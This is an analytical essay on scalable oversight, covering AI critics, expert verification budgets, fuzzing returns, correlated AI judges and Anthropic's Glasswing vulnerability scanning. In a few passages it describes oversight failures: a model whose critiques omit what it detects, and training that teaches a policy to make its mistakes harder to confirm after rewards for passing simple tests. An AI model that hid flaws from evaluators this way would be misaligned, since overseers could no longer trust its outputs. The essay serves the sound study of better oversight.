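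Open-ended work is harder still, because a medical report is not a choice between options that each belong to one field. The dose in the heart-drug report would pass this kind of supervision because the pharmacist and the statistician would each look for something to rule out in their own field and find nothing.

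## Do AI critics make flaws cheaper to confirm, or only cheaper to find?

AI critics have made flaws much easier to find. They make an individual flaw easier to confirm mainly when they supply something the evaluator can check directly, such as an input that crashes a program.

More accurate critics also save evaluators time by raising fewer false alarms. Suppose each claim takes ten minutes to check, however accurate the critic is. If 5 per cent of the critic's claims are true, as with the reports to curl in early 2025, the evaluator spends an average of 200 minutes for every real flaw. If 90 per cent are true, the average falls to about 11 minutes.

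### Critics for summaries

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people had unlimited time to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a passage. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

People who saw the model's critiques listed about 50 per cent more flaws and took only slightly longer, so the time per flaw fell by almost a third. That is the combined time for reading, finding flaws and confirming them. Most of the saving was probably in finding flaws and writing them up, because people took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3 per cent of those.

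Saunders and colleagues checked whether the group with help had simply accepted more false critiques. They included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw, which people found 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers considered 71 per cent of the critiques submitted with help valid, and 73 per cent of those submitted without. Help therefore didn't make people noticeably more gullible, but the writers considered more than a quarter of the critiques from both groups invalid. The writers may have been harsh, since they were judging criticism of their own work.

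This experiment was mainly about finding flaws, but a smaller result bears on confirming them. When two people compared critiques, they agreed on which was more helpful about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better. If critiques were much easier to judge than summaries, we might expect people to agree about them more often.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

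Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques convey everything it can detect. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In the first, the model chose by estimating how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and the summary with the less serious critique won.

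Using the model's own estimates to pick summaries gave better results than using its critiques. The model seems to have had information about quality that its critiques left out, and this gap was about as large for bigger models as for smaller ones. The estimates also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test.

A gap like this limits how much critics can help people confirm flaws. If a model gives the heart-drug report a low score without explaining why, the evaluator has no stated flaw to check. However, the model may not have detected a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might predict low ratings from clues such as writing style.

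### Critics for code

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

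CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and even ChatGPT, without the special training, caught more than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

The experiment provides strong evidence about finding bugs but only weak evidence about confirming them, because the contractors who rated the critiques could see a description of the known bug and mainly had to decide whether a critique matched it. McAleese and colleagues provided the description because raters agreed less without it, and because they worried that contractors would struggle to validate obscure claims. This suggests that even experienced programmers found it hard to confirm a critique without the description.

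Another part of the study comes closer to testing confirmation. Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. They often deleted comments, and they rejected many of the false claims but not all. Their critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones, but they still contained more invented bugs than critiques by people working alone.

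McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24 per cent of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people reviewed supposedly flawless answers a second time without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent.

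The 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with, so the difference between 24 and 6 per cent doesn't measure how much a critique helps someone confirm a flaw. To separate the two effects, researchers could have half the reviewers check those same answers with the critique and half without any help.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

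Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 in each of five subjects. At the first stage, participants answered a question. At the second, they saw two other people's answers and reasoning, criticised both, and gave their own answer. At the third, they also saw two people's critiques and judged those before answering. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average time at each stage.

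| Subject | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0%, 16.7 min | 75.0%, 16.0 min | 79.7%, 15.0 min |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7%, 16.3 min | 84.4%, 15.5 min | 85.9%, 12.6 min |

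Accuracy rose at every stage, and participants' confidence rose or stayed the same. On average, judging critiques took only about 10 per cent less time than writing them, even though the main work of criticising the answers had already been done.

Much of the rise in accuracy came from having more people work on each question. To account for this, Wen, Lou and colleagues compared one person who judged critiques with a majority vote among three people who had each written one, which takes a similar amount of work. The person judging critiques was zero to four percentage points more accurate, depending on the subject, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 64.

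The researchers then replaced the earlier participants with AI models. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 43.8 per cent right, while the larger of two models got 63.3 per cent. People who saw that model's answers scored 68.8 per cent. Those who also saw its critiques scored 70.3 per cent, one more correct answer out of 64, and those who saw a further layer of critiques scored 65.6 per cent. Participants spent between 21 and 25 minutes on a question with or without help.

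The results for English were also uneven, and critiques did not consistently help. Seeing the larger model's answers cut the average time from 22 minutes to 17 and nearly doubled accuracy, but adding its critiques lowered accuracy slightly, and a further layer raised it again. People usually did a little better than the model whose work they were judging, which is encouraging for oversight.

Participants also chose an answer rather than judging whether a particular critique was true. Someone could confirm a flaw in the reasoning and still pick the wrong option, or pick the right option without understanding the flaw.

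### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues tested a different kind of help in *Confirmation bias*. Over several weeks, they gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. A randomly chosen half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

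Participants who received the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 itself was right 75 per cent of the time, so the participants, who spent roughly 1,700 hours on research between them, did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants tended to become more confident in its answer after researching it. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it rarely changed their minds.

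Poor guidance was probably part of the problem. An expert in the subject reviewed the six suggestions for each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, the experts thought that only 39 per cent were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The study shows that general advice on checking can fail. Participants had no critic that identified where the error was, so the study did not test whether people can confirm a specific, true critique.

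In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with an older model before answering. They were right 69 per cent of the time, while the model alone scored 75 per cent. People who also saw the model argue for both options scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than both the model and unassisted people. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This fits a simple strategy of answering from your own knowledge when you have it and otherwise trusting the model.

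Harder questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the original experiment, where people could not already have known the answers because the questions were about long stories they had no time to finish. In that half, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

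### Code review at OpenAI

An evaluator with other work to do will not check every claim a critic makes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to OpenAI's code and to other organisations' code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 external changes a day.

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues had found the same with CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want the reviewer's comments to maximise

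$$P(\text{correct})\, C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\, C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The first term is the chance that a comment is correct multiplied by the savings from fixing the bug. The other terms subtract the cost of checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves two hours later, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 19 per cent chance of being correct. If the critic supplies evidence that cuts the check to five minutes, the threshold falls to 12 per cent. Faster confirmation therefore also makes it worthwhile to report flaws that are less likely to be real.

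At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the AI reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of how often they confirmed a flaw, because some will have ignored real bugs that were unimportant, and others may have accepted comments without checking them. They often made the changes with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which makes unchecked acceptance more likely. In those cases, one AI system may have reported a flaw and another may have helped change the code without anyone confirming that the flaw was real.

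Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. They have also seen fewer changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the tool is catching real bugs.

The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. The researchers accept more false alarms from automated checks during training, because no programmer has to read every one.

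### AI checkers before human experts

An AI system can decide which outputs an expert needs to read, rather than point out flaws to the expert. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs for unsolved mathematical problems and then checks them with separate AI agents. The checkers compare the claim word for word with the original problem, look up every citation, and examine the overall argument. If the proof passes, another agent checks it step by step.

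In the runs that used GPT-5.5, the checkers accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs. Mathematicians who had contributed the problems reviewed and accepted all 17.

The checkers accepted no proof that is known to be wrong. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the true share that are wrong could still be as high as 16 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation assumes that the proofs are independent, and some probably addressed the same problem, since QED solved only five of its 18 research projects.

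The experts did not review the other 197 proofs, so the figures don't show how many sound proofs the checkers rejected. If 20 of those were sound, the checkers would have rejected more than half of the correct proofs, and the result would still be 17 out of 17. A mathematician who wants one good proof may not mind, because the system can try again. Wrong rejections would do more harm in training, where the policy would lose reward for correct work.

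An and colleagues left the rejected proofs unreviewed partly to spare the experts, who had volunteered their time. They asked an expert to assess a proof at most once per problem, except in probability theory. The checkers saved the experts a lot of reading, but someone still had to read each accepted proof.

QED may also make that reading easier. It requires the AI system that writes a proof to give the exact statement of every theorem it cites, and to mark the difficult original steps and write them out in full. This addresses the uneven detail that First Proof's referees complained about. When An and colleagues dropped the citation rules in a small test, some proofs applied theorems correctly but explained them too briefly for experts to check easily.

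### Project Glasswing

The largest test of critics so far comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a project to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit, in important software. About 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, to examine their own systems. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, gives these totals for the open-source projects:

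| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Rated high or critical, then assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few itself. They first reproduced the problem and reassessed its severity. If the vulnerability was real, they checked whether a fix already existed, then wrote a detailed report for the project's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers.

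The model was much better at recognising a vulnerability than at judging how serious it was. By late May, people had assessed only 1,752 of the 6,202 reports it rated serious. They rejected 165 as false and downgraded another 493. If the assessed reports are typical, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 describe serious vulnerabilities.

Some maintainers asked to receive reports without waiting for an assessment. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unvetted reports, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. This saves the security firms work but leaves the maintainers to confirm the flaws.

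Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its bug reports because they needed more time to design fixes and were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

Some of these delays have causes other than the difficulty of confirming flaws. The 827 had already been confirmed, and designing a fix is separate work. Anthropic also expected more fixes soon, since many reports were recent and maintainers conventionally have 90 days before the details become public. But Anthropic does say that progress, once limited by how fast people could find vulnerabilities, is now limited by how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

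### Counts after the first update

On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) still said on its public dashboard that human assessment was the rate-limiting step. By then its models had reported 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent). Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports after a firm's review and another 3,225 directly, warning that these might include false positives. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the vulnerabilities.

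eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the dashboard's figures for May, when the firms had confirmed 1,726. Over the following 164 days, they confirmed about 26 vulnerabilities a day, while the models reported about 91 new candidates a day. People were confirming flaws at an impressive rate, and the backlog was still growing.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2 per cent includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers could not normally reach the affected code. A security firm can reproduce such a bug and correctly call it real, but the maintainer may reasonably decide that it is not a vulnerability worth fixing.

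Maintainers also disagreed with Claude about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared their ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. He also recalls that when Daniel Stenberg's team checked five findings in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

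Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the curl team later declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. It also counts roughly 1,654 duplicates, and 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Many of these judgments require project-specific knowledge that an outside security firm may not have.

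People who know the code can probably confirm flaws in it faster. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for the whole project. That is far more than the security firms had confirmed in open-source software, so most presumably came from partners checking their own systems.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said there was "something fishy about the data" in the May results. He complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

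Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed vulnerabilities, because attackers could use them. But Schneier was right that outsiders then had no way to check the 90.6 per cent figure. Anthropic has since published a cryptographic fingerprint of thousands of findings. Once it releases the details of a finding, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed them since. Until then, outsiders still have to rely on the security firms' judgment.

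### When a critic supplies a demonstration

Glasswing's assessors could often reproduce a vulnerability by running the software, which many evaluators can't do. In one case, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections, and built an attack that forges security certificates. A forged certificate would let a fake website pass as a real bank's. Only a specialist in cryptography could work out from the code that such a forgery is possible, but someone with much less expertise could run the attack on a test machine and see whether the library accepts the certificate.

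A counterexample can do the same for a mathematical claim. Suppose the appendix to the heart-drug report claims that its estimation method is never off by more than 5 per cent, but the proof skips the case of a hospital with only one patient. If the critic says only that the proof is incomplete, the evaluator would need a mathematician to check. If the critic instead supplies figures for a one-patient hospital where the estimate is off by 9 per cent, anyone who can use a spreadsheet can confirm that the claim is false. As with a disproof in Lean, this works only if the claim is false in the skipped case.

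Demonstrations like these can raise the verification ceiling. In the earlier worked example, the generalist had a budget of $100 per flaw and could confirm 60 per cent of the report's flaws by weight, but not the bug in the analysis code. Suppose the critic provides the code and a test that exposes the double counting, and the generalist needs 15 minutes to run it. At $40 an hour, that costs $10 and raises the ceiling to 75 per cent. A counterexample to the appendix that costs less than $100 to check would raise it to 85 per cent.

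The unsuitable statistical test accounts for the remaining 15 per cent, and confirming it takes some statistical knowledge even with a simulation. The critic finds flaws like this for the evaluator, but most of the difficulty of confirming them remains.

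## How quickly do returns shrink as the verification budget grows?

How quickly returns shrink depends mainly on how much the time needed to confirm a flaw varies between flaws. If nearly every flaw takes about an hour, a two-hour limit is enough for almost all of them, and a longer limit adds little. If some flaws take seconds and others take months, reviewers with a larger budget can keep confirming more flaws, but each additional one takes longer.

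### Costs that vary by factors of ten

Suppose the cost of confirming a flaw follows a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Let the median be one hour and the standard deviation one factor of ten, so that about two-thirds of flaws take between six minutes and ten hours. If expensive flaws are no more serious on average than cheap ones, the verification ceiling with a limit of *B* hours per flaw is

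$$V(B) = \Phi(\log_{10} B)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. These costs are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Limit per flaw | Flaws confirmed | Increase in the limit per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 16% | |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.6 minutes |
| 10 hours | 84% | 16 minutes |
| 100 hours | 98% | 6.6 hours |
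| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 420 hours |

The last column overstates how much time a higher limit adds, because an evaluator who confirms a flaw in five minutes doesn't use the rest of the time. The evaluator spends an average of 39 minutes on each flaw with a one-hour limit, about 3 hours with a ten-hour limit, and 7.7 hours with a 100-hour limit.

For 100 flaws, raising the limit from one hour to ten therefore takes about 230 extra hours and confirms 34 more flaws, or nearly 7 hours per additional flaw. Raising it to 100 hours takes another 470 hours and confirms 14 more, or about 35 hours per additional flaw. Returns still shrink, but by a factor of five instead of 25.

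This saving depends on the critic being right. If a claim is false and the evaluator can neither confirm nor refute it, the evaluator uses all the time allowed. With a 100-hour limit, a few such claims would take hundreds of hours.

### Thin and heavy tails

Other distributions with the same median give very different results. In a thin-tailed case, the share of unconfirmed flaws might halve with every extra hour, so *V*(*B*) = 1 − 2<sup>−*B*</sup>. In a heavier-tailed case, the unconfirmed share might be 1/(1 + √*B*). Both formulas are also illustrations.

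| Limit per flaw | Thin tail | Log-normal | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 99.9% | 84% | 76% |
| 100 hours | Almost 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 hours | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 97% |

With the thin tail, a developer should stop at a few hours. With the heavier tail, evaluators confirm fewer flaws at every limit above an hour, but the developer has more reason to keep raising the limit, because raising it from 100 to 1,000 hours adds 6 percentage points, compared with 2 in the log-normal case.

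A developer who has only measured what evaluators can confirm in an hour cannot tell these cases apart. Even with a ten-hour limit, the developer would need roughly 100 flaws to distinguish 84 per cent from 76 per cent with reasonable confidence. At about three hours per flaw, finding out whether a bigger budget is worthwhile would take about 300 hours of work.

### What it costs to find more bugs

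The best-measured example of shrinking returns comes from fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs twice as fast, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. For example, if finding five more bugs takes 100 times as many machines, finding another five takes 100 times as many again.

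Their data came from more than four years of processor time, two widely used fuzzers and almost 300 open-source programs. For 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, they plotted the number of extra vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines. A straight line explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, depending on how long each run lasted.

That fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because running totals can only rise and so tend to look smooth. Most of the other data measure how much of a program's code the tests reached, which is only a proxy for finding bugs. Böhme and Falk also simulated the extra machines by treating eight hours on one machine as one hour on eight. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real returns would probably shrink faster.

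The pattern also had exceptions. For wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, 64 simulated machines reached no more code than eight. For the libxml2 library, progress sped up unexpectedly partway through a long run, so a flat stretch doesn't always mean more testing is useless.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The chance that *n* inputs all miss it is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected number of bugs found is

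$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$$

If one input in a million triggers a bug, testing 10,000 inputs gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it, while testing ten million will almost certainly find it. *S*(*n*) is therefore roughly the number of bugs for which *p<sub>i</sub>* is greater than 1/*n*.

Now suppose the probabilities are so widely spread that there are *k* bugs for every factor of ten: *k* with a probability between 1/10 and 1/100, another *k* between 1/100 and 1/1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in inputs then brings *k* more bugs within reach, which gives

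$$S(n) \approx k \log_{10} n$$

To find one more bug, the fuzzer has to multiply its inputs by 10<sup>1/*k*</sup>. If *k* is 5, each additional bug takes 58 per cent more inputs than the last.

If every bug had the same probability *p*, the fuzzer would find nearly all of them soon after *n* passed 1/*p*, and the law would fail. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with widely spread probabilities and got an approximately straight line. They present the spread as a possible explanation for the law.

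Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a more general formula, in which the rate of new discoveries after time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>−α</sup>. When α is 1, the total follows the logarithmic law. Drawing on earlier experiments, they put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing. At α = 2, 90 per cent of the discoveries a fuzzer will ever make after week one come by the end of week ten.

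For bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, Lohn and Jackson put α at about 0.4. At that value, searching for ten times as long yields about four times as many vulnerabilities. But a bounty programme can attract new people with different skills, so this doesn't show that one person's returns would shrink as slowly.

### A challenge to the law

*UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) suggested that its results might cast doubt on Böhme and Falk's law. In its system, a central scheduler coordinates many processors so that they share discoveries quickly and rarely repeat one another's work. On average, running the system on many processors for an hour reached more of a program than running an ordinary fuzzer on one processor for the same total processor time, which the paper called "super-linear acceleration".

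The final version of the paper, *UltraFuzz* (2020), withdraws the challenge. The new system reached 0.99 times as many program branches as the ordinary fuzzer with 8 processor-hours of computing, and 1.06 times as many with 128. The researchers expect the effect to fade once a fuzzer has explored most of a program, and they accept that the law still applies to their system. Better coordination makes each processor-hour more productive, but the remaining bugs are still harder to find.

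### AI agents with larger budgets

Returns are less regular for AI agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 12 Windows components without their source code and let each model generate three million tokens per component. The table shows how many new bugs three of the models found.

| Model | First million tokens | Second million | Third million |
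|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Under the logarithmic law, the third million should yield about 60 per cent as many bugs as the second. Grok and DeepSeek fell short of that, though they found few bugs overall. Sol found nearly twice as many bugs in the third million as in the second. A developer who stopped paying for Sol when its returns fell would have missed more than a third of its bugs.

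Grok's reports also became less useful. All 18 reports it submitted in the first million tokens described new bugs, but only one of the 12 in the last million did.

More budget can also achieve very little when the agent lacks something else it needs. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether models can find flaws in the rules that determine what each user may do. When the researchers raised the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, models succeeded in eight of 160 attempts, and five of those successes came within the original limits. The models solved only three of the ten tasks.

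### Finding is not confirming

All these figures describe finding flaws, so they are weak evidence about how *V*(*B*) grows. The flaws a fuzzer finds are unusually easy to confirm, because each comes with an input that crashes the program.

Even for the same searcher, confirming a flaw can take far more resources than finding it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 attempts by an AI agent to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. Verifying a suspected vulnerability took 11.1 times as many resources as forming the suspicion, and verification used 73.8 per cent of the budget. The agent gave up on 63 per cent of the checks it started. Some of those suspicions must have been false, so the figure doesn't show how many real flaws took too many resources to confirm.

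The arithmetic behind the logarithmic law still applies to verifying AI output. If the amounts of effort needed to confirm different flaws are spread evenly across many factors of ten, each tenfold increase in the effort limit will add about the same number of confirmed flaws. Fuzzing cannot show whether they are spread that way.

### Adding reviewers

A developer can also spend a larger budget on more people. Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of confirming a particular flaw and reviewers succeed or fail independently. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one confirms it is

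$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the chance that a reviewer confirms a given flaw, is 50 per cent, each extra reviewer halves the share of flaws that nobody confirms. Seven reviewers together would then confirm over 99 per cent of the flaws.

The formula overestimates how many flaws reviewers will confirm when some flaws are harder than others. In every column of the table, a single reviewer confirms half of the flaws on average. In the third column, each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of confirming any flaw in one half and a 10 per cent chance for any flaw in the other. In the last column, the reviewers share a blind spot covering a fifth of the flaws, which none of them can confirm, and each has a 62.5 per cent chance of confirming any other flaw.

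| Reviewers | Equal chances | Easy and hard flaws | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 80% |

When some flaws are easy and others hard, ten reviewers confirm fewer flaws than three reviewers would if every flaw were equally difficult. In the last column, the sixth to tenth reviewers confirm almost no additional flaws.

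Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove a general version of this result for repeated attempts by a language model. If *p* is the average chance of success per attempt, the share of problems solved in *n* attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and it falls below that limit whenever the chances differ between problems. For example, if a reviewer's chance of confirming a flaw varied evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across flaws, *n* reviewers would miss 1/(*n* + 1) of them. Confirming 99 per cent would then take 99 reviewers, compared with seven if the chance were 50 per cent for every flaw.

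At large budgets, the flaws that almost nobody can confirm determine how slowly the share of flaws confirmed rises. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a similar result for repeated attempts at a set of problems. The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate across problems can fall much more slowly if enough of them have success rates close to zero.

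AI reviewers are cheap to add, but they make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on about 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using more varied judges may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or random seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

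These effective numbers apply to averaging judges' votes, not to the chance that at least one judge is right. The 5.1 per cent of items that all nine judges got wrong is a better guide to that chance, because no way of choosing among their answers could have got more than 94.9 per cent of the items right.

Adding reviewers also makes it more likely that at least one will confirm a flaw that isn't there. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims about flaws, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five independent reviewers will accept a given false claim. The developer could ask the reviewer who accepted a claim to show the others why. This works well for a specific error in a calculation, but less well for a matter of judgment.

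### When a new tool moves the curve

A single new tool can speed up checks for many flaws. If it made every check in the log-normal example ten times faster, evaluators could confirm 84 per cent of flaws in an hour instead of 50 per cent, the same share as if the developer had raised the limit to ten hours.

Most tools help with only some flaws. Suppose a tool lets an evaluator take only a few minutes to confirm each of half the flaws that used to take more than an hour. With a one-hour limit, the evaluator could then confirm at most 75 per cent of all flaws, up from 50 per cent. Without the tool, reaching 75 per cent would require a limit of almost five hours.

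Kim, Lee and colleagues' benchmark gives a measured example, though again for finding flaws. With a disassembler, which turns a program's machine code into a form that is easier to analyse, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 46 bugs in its first million tokens per component. Without one, it found only 23 in two million. The researchers ran the test without a disassembler only once, but the difference is large.

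Practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted drew a similar lesson from the logarithmic law. One argued that better ways of generating inputs and learning from the results could reduce the resources needed to find bugs by orders of magnitude. *Code-Augur* (2026) is a recent attempt at this. Its AI agent infers rules that a program should always obey, and a fuzzer tries to break them. The inferred rules led directly to many more discoveries than ordinary fuzzing, which found a few relatively shallow bugs.

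### Which flaws remain after training

Training, by contrast, lowers the curve, because it mainly removes the flaws that evaluators can confirm within the limit. A ceiling measured before training is therefore too high for the model after training.

Take 100 flaws from the log-normal example, of which evaluators can confirm 50 within an hour. Suppose training removes 90 per cent of those and leaves the others alone. That leaves five cheap flaws and 50 expensive ones:

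| Limit per flaw | Ceiling before training | Ceiling after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 9% |
| 10 hours | 84% | 71% |
| 100 hours | 98% | 96% |

Evaluators would now need a limit of about four hours to confirm half of the remaining flaws.

The percentage fell from 50 to 9 even though training left the policy's outputs with 45 fewer flaws. The number of flaws that evaluators cannot confirm within an hour is still 50. A developer who looked only at the percentage might conclude that the evaluators had become less competent, and one who looked only at the number of confirmed flaws might conclude that the policy was nearly flawless.

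The example also assumes that training has no effect on the flaws that are slow to confirm. If good habits carried over and training removed half of those too, only 30 flaws would remain, and the ceiling at one hour would be 17 per cent. The policy might instead learn to make its mistakes harder to confirm, as the programming model did in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment when training rewarded it for passing simple tests. If 20 of the flaws that were quick to confirm came back in a form that was slow to confirm, 75 flaws would remain and the ceiling would be 7 per cent.

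A similar effect occurs in software testing. Böhme and Falk note that developers fix the bugs that fuzzers find, so the same machines then find fewer new ones. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-source programs that Google fuzzes continuously. Developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection, but the median time between a bug's introduction and its fix was 324 days. Most of these bugs had gone unnoticed for a long time, perhaps in some cases because nobody had yet set up fuzzing for the affected code.

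Raising the budget for a second round of training helps, but most of the flaws left afterwards are again ones that evaluators can't confirm within the budget. In the example, evaluators with ten hours per flaw could confirm 39 of the 55 remaining flaws. If training removed 90 per cent of those 39, about 20 of the original 100 flaws would be left, and evaluators with the same limit could confirm only four of them.

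## What do AI companies pay for expert checking, and what does it buy?

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on work by human experts. They probably pay Mercor, one of the main intermediaries, an average of about $165 an hour, and much more for some lawyers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the money goes to checking outputs. For some of the checking, an expert writes a rubric once and a model applies it to many outputs. This costs very little per output but catches only the kinds of flaw the expert foresaw.

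### The intermediaries

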